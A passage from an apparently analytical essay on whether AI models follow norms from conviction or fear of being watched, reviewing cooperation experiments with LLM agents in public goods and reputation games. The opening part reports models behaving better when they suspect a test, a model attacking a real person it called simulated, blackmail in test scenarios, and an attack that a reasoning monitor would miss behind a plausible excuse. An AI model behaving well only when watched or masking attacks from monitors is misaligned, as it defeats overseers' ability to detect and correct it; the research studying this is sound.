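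Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 90 per cent of the time, researchers will record attacks in 2 per cent of runs. In real work that raised no suspicion, the rate would be ten times as high. The same problem may affect the drop in blackmail after Anthropic trained models on stories about admirable AIs, because the scenarios it used were also tests that a model might recognise.

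A model that suspects a scenario isn't real can also look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were made up. It might behave better if it thought real people would suffer, just as someone who steals in a video game may be honest in a shop. Mythos 5, though, called a real person simulated and attacked him. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real.

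A person or model that follows a norm when watched may still hold it sincerely. Being watched reminds people of what others expect, and those expectations are part of why people follow social norms. But a person's neighbours may see him at any time, while a model may do most of its work where nobody checks until later. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff discovered the July attack only after noticing unusual data transfers. Even a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can miss an attack if the reasoning contains a plausible excuse, and Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one for this reason.

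### Telling conviction from compliance

Researchers could learn more by separately varying whether a model has reason to think someone is watching and whether others still follow the norm. The table shows how we would expect a model to behave under each of three kinds of motive when breaking the norm is advantageous.

| Situation | Private conviction | Social norm | Fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
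| Watched, and others follow the norm | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it |
| Unwatched, but others follow the norm | Follows it | Usually follows it | Breaks it |
| Watched, but others have stopped following it | Follows it | Usually breaks it | Follows it if the watcher would punish |

How much a model should adjust to what others do depends on the norm. A model should refuse to attack strangers whatever other agents do, but if everyone in an office has stopped wearing ties, it should stop advising newcomers to wear one.

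The test works only if the model knows the norm, which researchers can check by asking it separately, as AISI did. Breaking the norm must also be easy, so that researchers do not mistake practical obstacles for good conduct. Researchers would need about 140 runs in each condition to distinguish a breach rate of 2 per cent when the model is watched from one of 10 per cent when it is unwatched.

It is hard to make a model believe that nobody is watching. If it finds a note in its files saying that the monitoring system has broken down, it may suspect that a tester planted the note. Researchers could instead try to weaken the internal features that are active when a model suspects a test, and see whether it behaves worse. They could also search records of ordinary work for moments when the model had an easy chance to break a norm, and compare how often it did so with how often it does so in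 tests. If the two rates matched over thousands of such moments, it would be much harder to argue that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test.

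## Whether shared stories sustain cooperation among AI agents

Most tests of whether a model follows a norm present a single model with a temptation to break it. In an economic game, an AI agent also has partners whose choices affect its payoff, and sometimes a reputation that affects how they treat it. These games are the closest AI test of the claim that shared stories keep people cooperating.

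### The same bedtime story

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) had AI agents read a story and then play a public goods game. The agents were copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They played five rounds of the four-player game from the earlier example, in which a player gains 6.25 tokens a round by keeping all 10. After each round, they learned the group's total contribution and their own payoff.

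Of the twelve possible prompts, eight contained a short summary of a story about cooperation, two contained a nonsense story, one told the agent to maximise its own reward, and one gave no instruction. In the first experiment, all four agents had the same prompt, and each prompt was tested in 100 games. In a variant, one of the four was a free-rider that never contributed. In the mixed groups, each agent received one of the twelve prompts at random.

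The table shows earnings over five rounds and contributions as a share of all the tokens agents could have contributed, excluding the permanent free-rider's tokens. The earnings for shared prompts follow from the contributions, because each token contributed adds half a token to the group's total.

| Prompt | Contributed, shared prompt | Contributed, with a free-rider | Earned, shared prompt | Earned, mixed group |
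|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OldManSons" (best story) | 96% | 61% | 74.0 | 63.6 |
| "Odyssey" (weakest story) | 71% | 55% | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Average of the eight stories | 86% | 61% | 71.6 | 66.1 |
| Average of the two nonsense stories | 69% | 60% | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| No instruction | 55% | 49% | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| Maximise own reward | 48% | 50% | 62.0 | 90.9 |

Agents with the best story did well in groups that shared it but badly in mixed groups, where the self-interested agents earned the most. This fits the view that stories help by coordinating people, since a cooperative norm benefits those who follow it only if enough others do too. The agents also adjusted to each other's behavior, and when a group included a permanent free-rider, the other three contributed less.

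But nothing in the procedure told agents what the others had read, so, like the households in Quialana that heard the radio drama on CD, they had no reason to think their partners knew the same story. The earnings also suggest that sharing a story made little difference to what agents did. If each prompt came up equally often, agents in mixed groups earned 69.4 tokens on average, which means they contributed about 77 per cent of their tokens, compared with an average of 78 per cent across the twelve kinds of shared group. By the same calculation, agents with cooperative stories contributed nearly nine tenths of their tokens in mixed groups, about as much as when all four had the same story. They earned less in mixed groups mainly because their partners contributed less.

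In groups of 32, average contributions with the eight stories rose slightly, to 90 per cent, which is also hard to explain by coordination. An agent in a group that size gains 9.5 tokens a round by keeping all 10, and has to count on 31 others instead of three. If it were weighing up whether enough others would cooperate, it should have become more hesitant.

About four in five of the mixed groups also contained at least one agent without a cooperative story, and about three in ten contained one told to maximise its own reward, so mixing was not the only way they differed from the shared groups. Großmann and colleagues have not yet tested groups in which every agent has a cooperative story but the stories differ.

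The prompt's wording is another problem. It began, "Your behavior is influenced by the following bedtime story", so an agent that contributed more after a tale about teamwork may simply have been following an instruction. The stories were also full of words about teamwork, which might have increased contributions even without a plot. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people contributed more after merely seeing words that suggested cooperation. In the paper's own simulations, GPT-4o mini agents usually responded to such cues in the same direction as people, but often too strongly.

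Even the nonsense stories raised contributions well above the level seen with no instruction. When a free-rider was present, cooperative stories did hardly better than nonsense ones, although that is when a group most needs a norm. Großmann and colleagues do not claim that their agents respond to stories as people do. They tested a single model and did not control for the stories' complexity or emotional tone.

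### Reputation across generations

Großmann and colleagues' agents could respond to a free-rider only by giving less to everyone. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let agents treat generous and selfish partners differently. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they used. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give units to a new partner, who received twice the amount given. The donor saw what share of its units the recipient had given away in the previous round and to whom, what that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

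The richer half then survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. This continued for ten generations. Like the students in Baum and Richerson's experiment, the newcomers learned from plain advice rather than stories.

Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations, GPT-4o became less so, and Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. Claude succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum of initial generosity to avoid sliding into mutual defection. If so, a shared story might help by raising what agents expect of one another at the start. But with only five runs, there is a one in ten chance that the two failures would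 have the two lowest starting points even if initial generosity made no difference.

When donors saw only the recipient's last gift instead of a longer record, Claude's improvement was smaller and Gemini's disappeared. The longer record may have let donors excuse someone who had refused to help a miser, or it may just have shown them how generous the group was.

### Punishment and reward

Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version in which donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents ended up richer than without this option, though they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's punished in 14 per cent and ended up much poorer. Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement may have had little to do with punishment, although a threat can work without anyone carrying it out.

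In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member could spend one token to either take three from another member or give that member one. In the human experiment they adapted, players contributed 18.3 of their 20 tokens on average and punished 1.66 times for every reward. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B contributed slightly more, 18.7 tokens, but punished only 0.06 times for every reward. None of the models punished more often than it rewarded.

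Discouraging free-riding takes more tokens with rewards than with punishment. If all seven agents are in the same group and the multiplier is 1.6, an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the free-rider. To make contributing equally attractive through rewards, agents would have to spend 16 tokens on every contributor in every round. A group that relies on rewards may therefore do well only while nobody is determined to exploit it.

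The same study included early reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. One of them, o1-mini, contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, and its explanations included the point that it would earn the most by contributing nothing.

More recent models also defect when they have no incentive to cooperate, whether or not they reason first. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games and told them to maximise their own points. In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, almost always defected. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved under different arrangements.

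| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| A single round | 7% |
| Changing partners, with the records of each partner and that partner's past partners | 23% |
| Changing partners, with each partner's own record only | 32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Binding contracts that attach payments to actions | 80% |

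Reputation did surprisingly little to increase cooperation here, and the fuller record reduced it, contrary to what Vallinder and Hughes had found. Agents even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also hardly ever said they were following a social norm. When they cooperated under a contract, they usually cited their own interest, so this was not norm-following in Bicchieri's sense.

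The instruction to maximise points makes that unsurprising. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that the experimenter supplies the stakes in such games, so the results show that models can sustain norms but don't show what they would care about otherwise. The stag hunt is more revealing, because a player who wants the most points should hunt stag if the other player will, yet GPT-5.2 regularly failed to. This is a real coordination problem that a shared story might help solve.

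### Gossip among agents

Reputation worked much better in an experiment reported in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Agents alternated between giving and receiving and never met the same partner twice. After each encounter, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from approving to critical. Zhu and colleagues cite Wiessner's work on the Ju/'hoansi as evidence that criticism can enforce norms.

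Let *c* and *b* again be the cost of giving and its value to the recipient, and suppose that an agent values a point in the next round as much as a fraction *γ* of a point now. A donor loses *c* now but can expect *b* in the next round if its good name persuades the next donor to give. Giving therefore pays if

*γ* ≥ *c*/*b*.

The four reasoning models in the study never gave without gossip, but gave in 69 to 100 per cent of cases with it. They mostly refused again when the game had a known last round, because nobody has a selfish reason to give in that round, and so nobody has one in any earlier round. Some of the chat models cooperated even then.

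Agents gave less and less to a greedy newcomer as bad reports about it spread. The researchers also added two agents that gave nothing, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still ended up better off than this pair, because they checked the gossip against their own experience.

Gossip had far less effect in Samu and colleagues' experiment with people, who left many messages unsent and sometimes competed with the players they were judging. The difference between Zhu and colleagues' results and Tewolde and colleagues' results is harder to explain. Tewolde and colleagues' agents saw only records of past moves, while Zhu and colleagues' agents read judgements of those moves. Zhu and colleagues also gave future rounds more weight and did not mix different models in the same way.

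Another test suggests that the judgements mattered. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and did not say which number meant good, cooperation fell sharply. Agents can use reputation only if they agree on what a report means, and a shared story about who deserves help might let them agree.

### Learning to punish

Agents that start with no knowledge of norms have to learn both to punish and to obey. Raphael Köster and colleagues studied this in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (released in 2020, published in 2022). Their agents, which were not language models, learned by trial and error in a simulated world where some berries were poisonous. The harm came so long after eating that agents had trouble connecting it with the berries. A taboo on those berries helped because other agents punished any agent that ate them.

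When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply. They also did better in the middle stages of learning, probably because the extra taboo gave them more practice. This result goes beyond the argument that silly rules let members see whether their group still enforces its norms, because here the taboo helped create the habit of enforcement. It also suggests that even a story with a pointless taboo could be useful to a group, as long as its members then punish people who break it.

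### Conventions without a story

Agents can also settle on a convention without a story, a sanction or a leader. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes an experiment that repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its last five encounters, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group. With every model except the oldest, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

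The groups favoured some letters even when individual agents did not. With no history, Llama 3.1 70B chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from an even split. But it responded differently to equivalent histories. After one failed match playing M and another playing Q, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This difference tilted choices towards M by the third encounter, and later encounters reinforced the tilt. Testing a model by itself would therefore not reveal which norm a group of its copies would adopt.

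The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the group to overturn the convention. A comparable experiment with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent. If the same is true of stories, a few agents committed to a bad story could sometimes change a whole group's conduct.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training text and produced the expected result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that recognising the game would not tell agents which letter to converge on, and that memorised text can hardly explain a bias that appears only in groups. This defends the collective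 bias well, but the convergence less well. In any case, the game shows only that agents can coordinate without a story. It does not test whether they can resist free-riding without one, because nobody gains by breaking the convention.

### How agents differ from human players

In public goods games, people usually start by contributing about half of their endowment, then give less over time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that contributions from Qwen 2.5 agents stayed flat or rose at every model size. The agents cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not defect in the last round when they were told it was the last. So if agents given a story keep contributing for five rounds, we cannot assume that the story prevented a decline.

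A longer memory can reduce cooperation. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 per cent when it saw 80. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, almost always cooperated, however many rounds it saw.

Models can also often identify the purpose of the experiment they are in. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of groups of agents, had six recent models infer each study's purpose from its instructions. For studies of public goods and shared resources, they were correct about 91 per cent of the time. The models also classified about half of all the instructions as steering agents unnecessarily. When the auditors reran a study of how fake news spreads without an instruction to show confirmation bias, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

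### Crossing stories with sanctions

A better experiment would adapt the one proposed earlier for people, varying separately whether agents share a story and whether they can punish. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages about the norm, and both together in people, and found that punishment worked better when combined with messages. The experiment with AI agents could reuse the four-player game, without announcing which round is last.

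In shared groups, all four agents would read the same cooperative story, and in mixed groups each would read a different one. Each story would appear equally often in both kinds of group, so that only the sharing differed. Half the groups would also learn, truthfully, whether their members had read the same story. The prompt would present the story as something the agent had read, without mentioning any influence on its behaviour.

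In half the groups of each kind, an agent could spend one token to take three from a free-rider. As in the earlier example, deterring a free-rider would take all three of the other agents, so they would have to rely on one another. The main explanations lead to much the same predictions for agents as they do for people.

| If agents mainly | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow their own prompt | Sharing makes no difference | Sharing makes no difference |
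| Respond to sanctions | Low contributions, whatever the stories | High contributions, whatever the stories |
| Use stories to coordinate | Sharing helps somewhat if agents know of it | Sharing helps most if agents know of it |

*Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers who study norms among agents have to measure expectations as well as behavior. Before each round, researchers could ask a copy of each agent what it expects the others to contribute and what it thinks they would approve of. If the shared story works through coordination, these answers should change before the contributions do.

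Other groups would read either an article with the same teamwork words but no plot, or a story unrelated to cooperation. Researchers could present the game as a team of agents sharing a computing budget to make it harder to recognise, then ask separate copies of the model what the experiment was about. They should also repeat the whole experiment with a permanent free-rider, because in that condition Großmann and colleagues' stories no longer did better than nonsense.

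In Großmann and colleagues' groups of four, contributions under the same prompt mostly had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 100 groups in each of the eight main conditions to detect a 5-point change in the effect of sharing when punishment is added.
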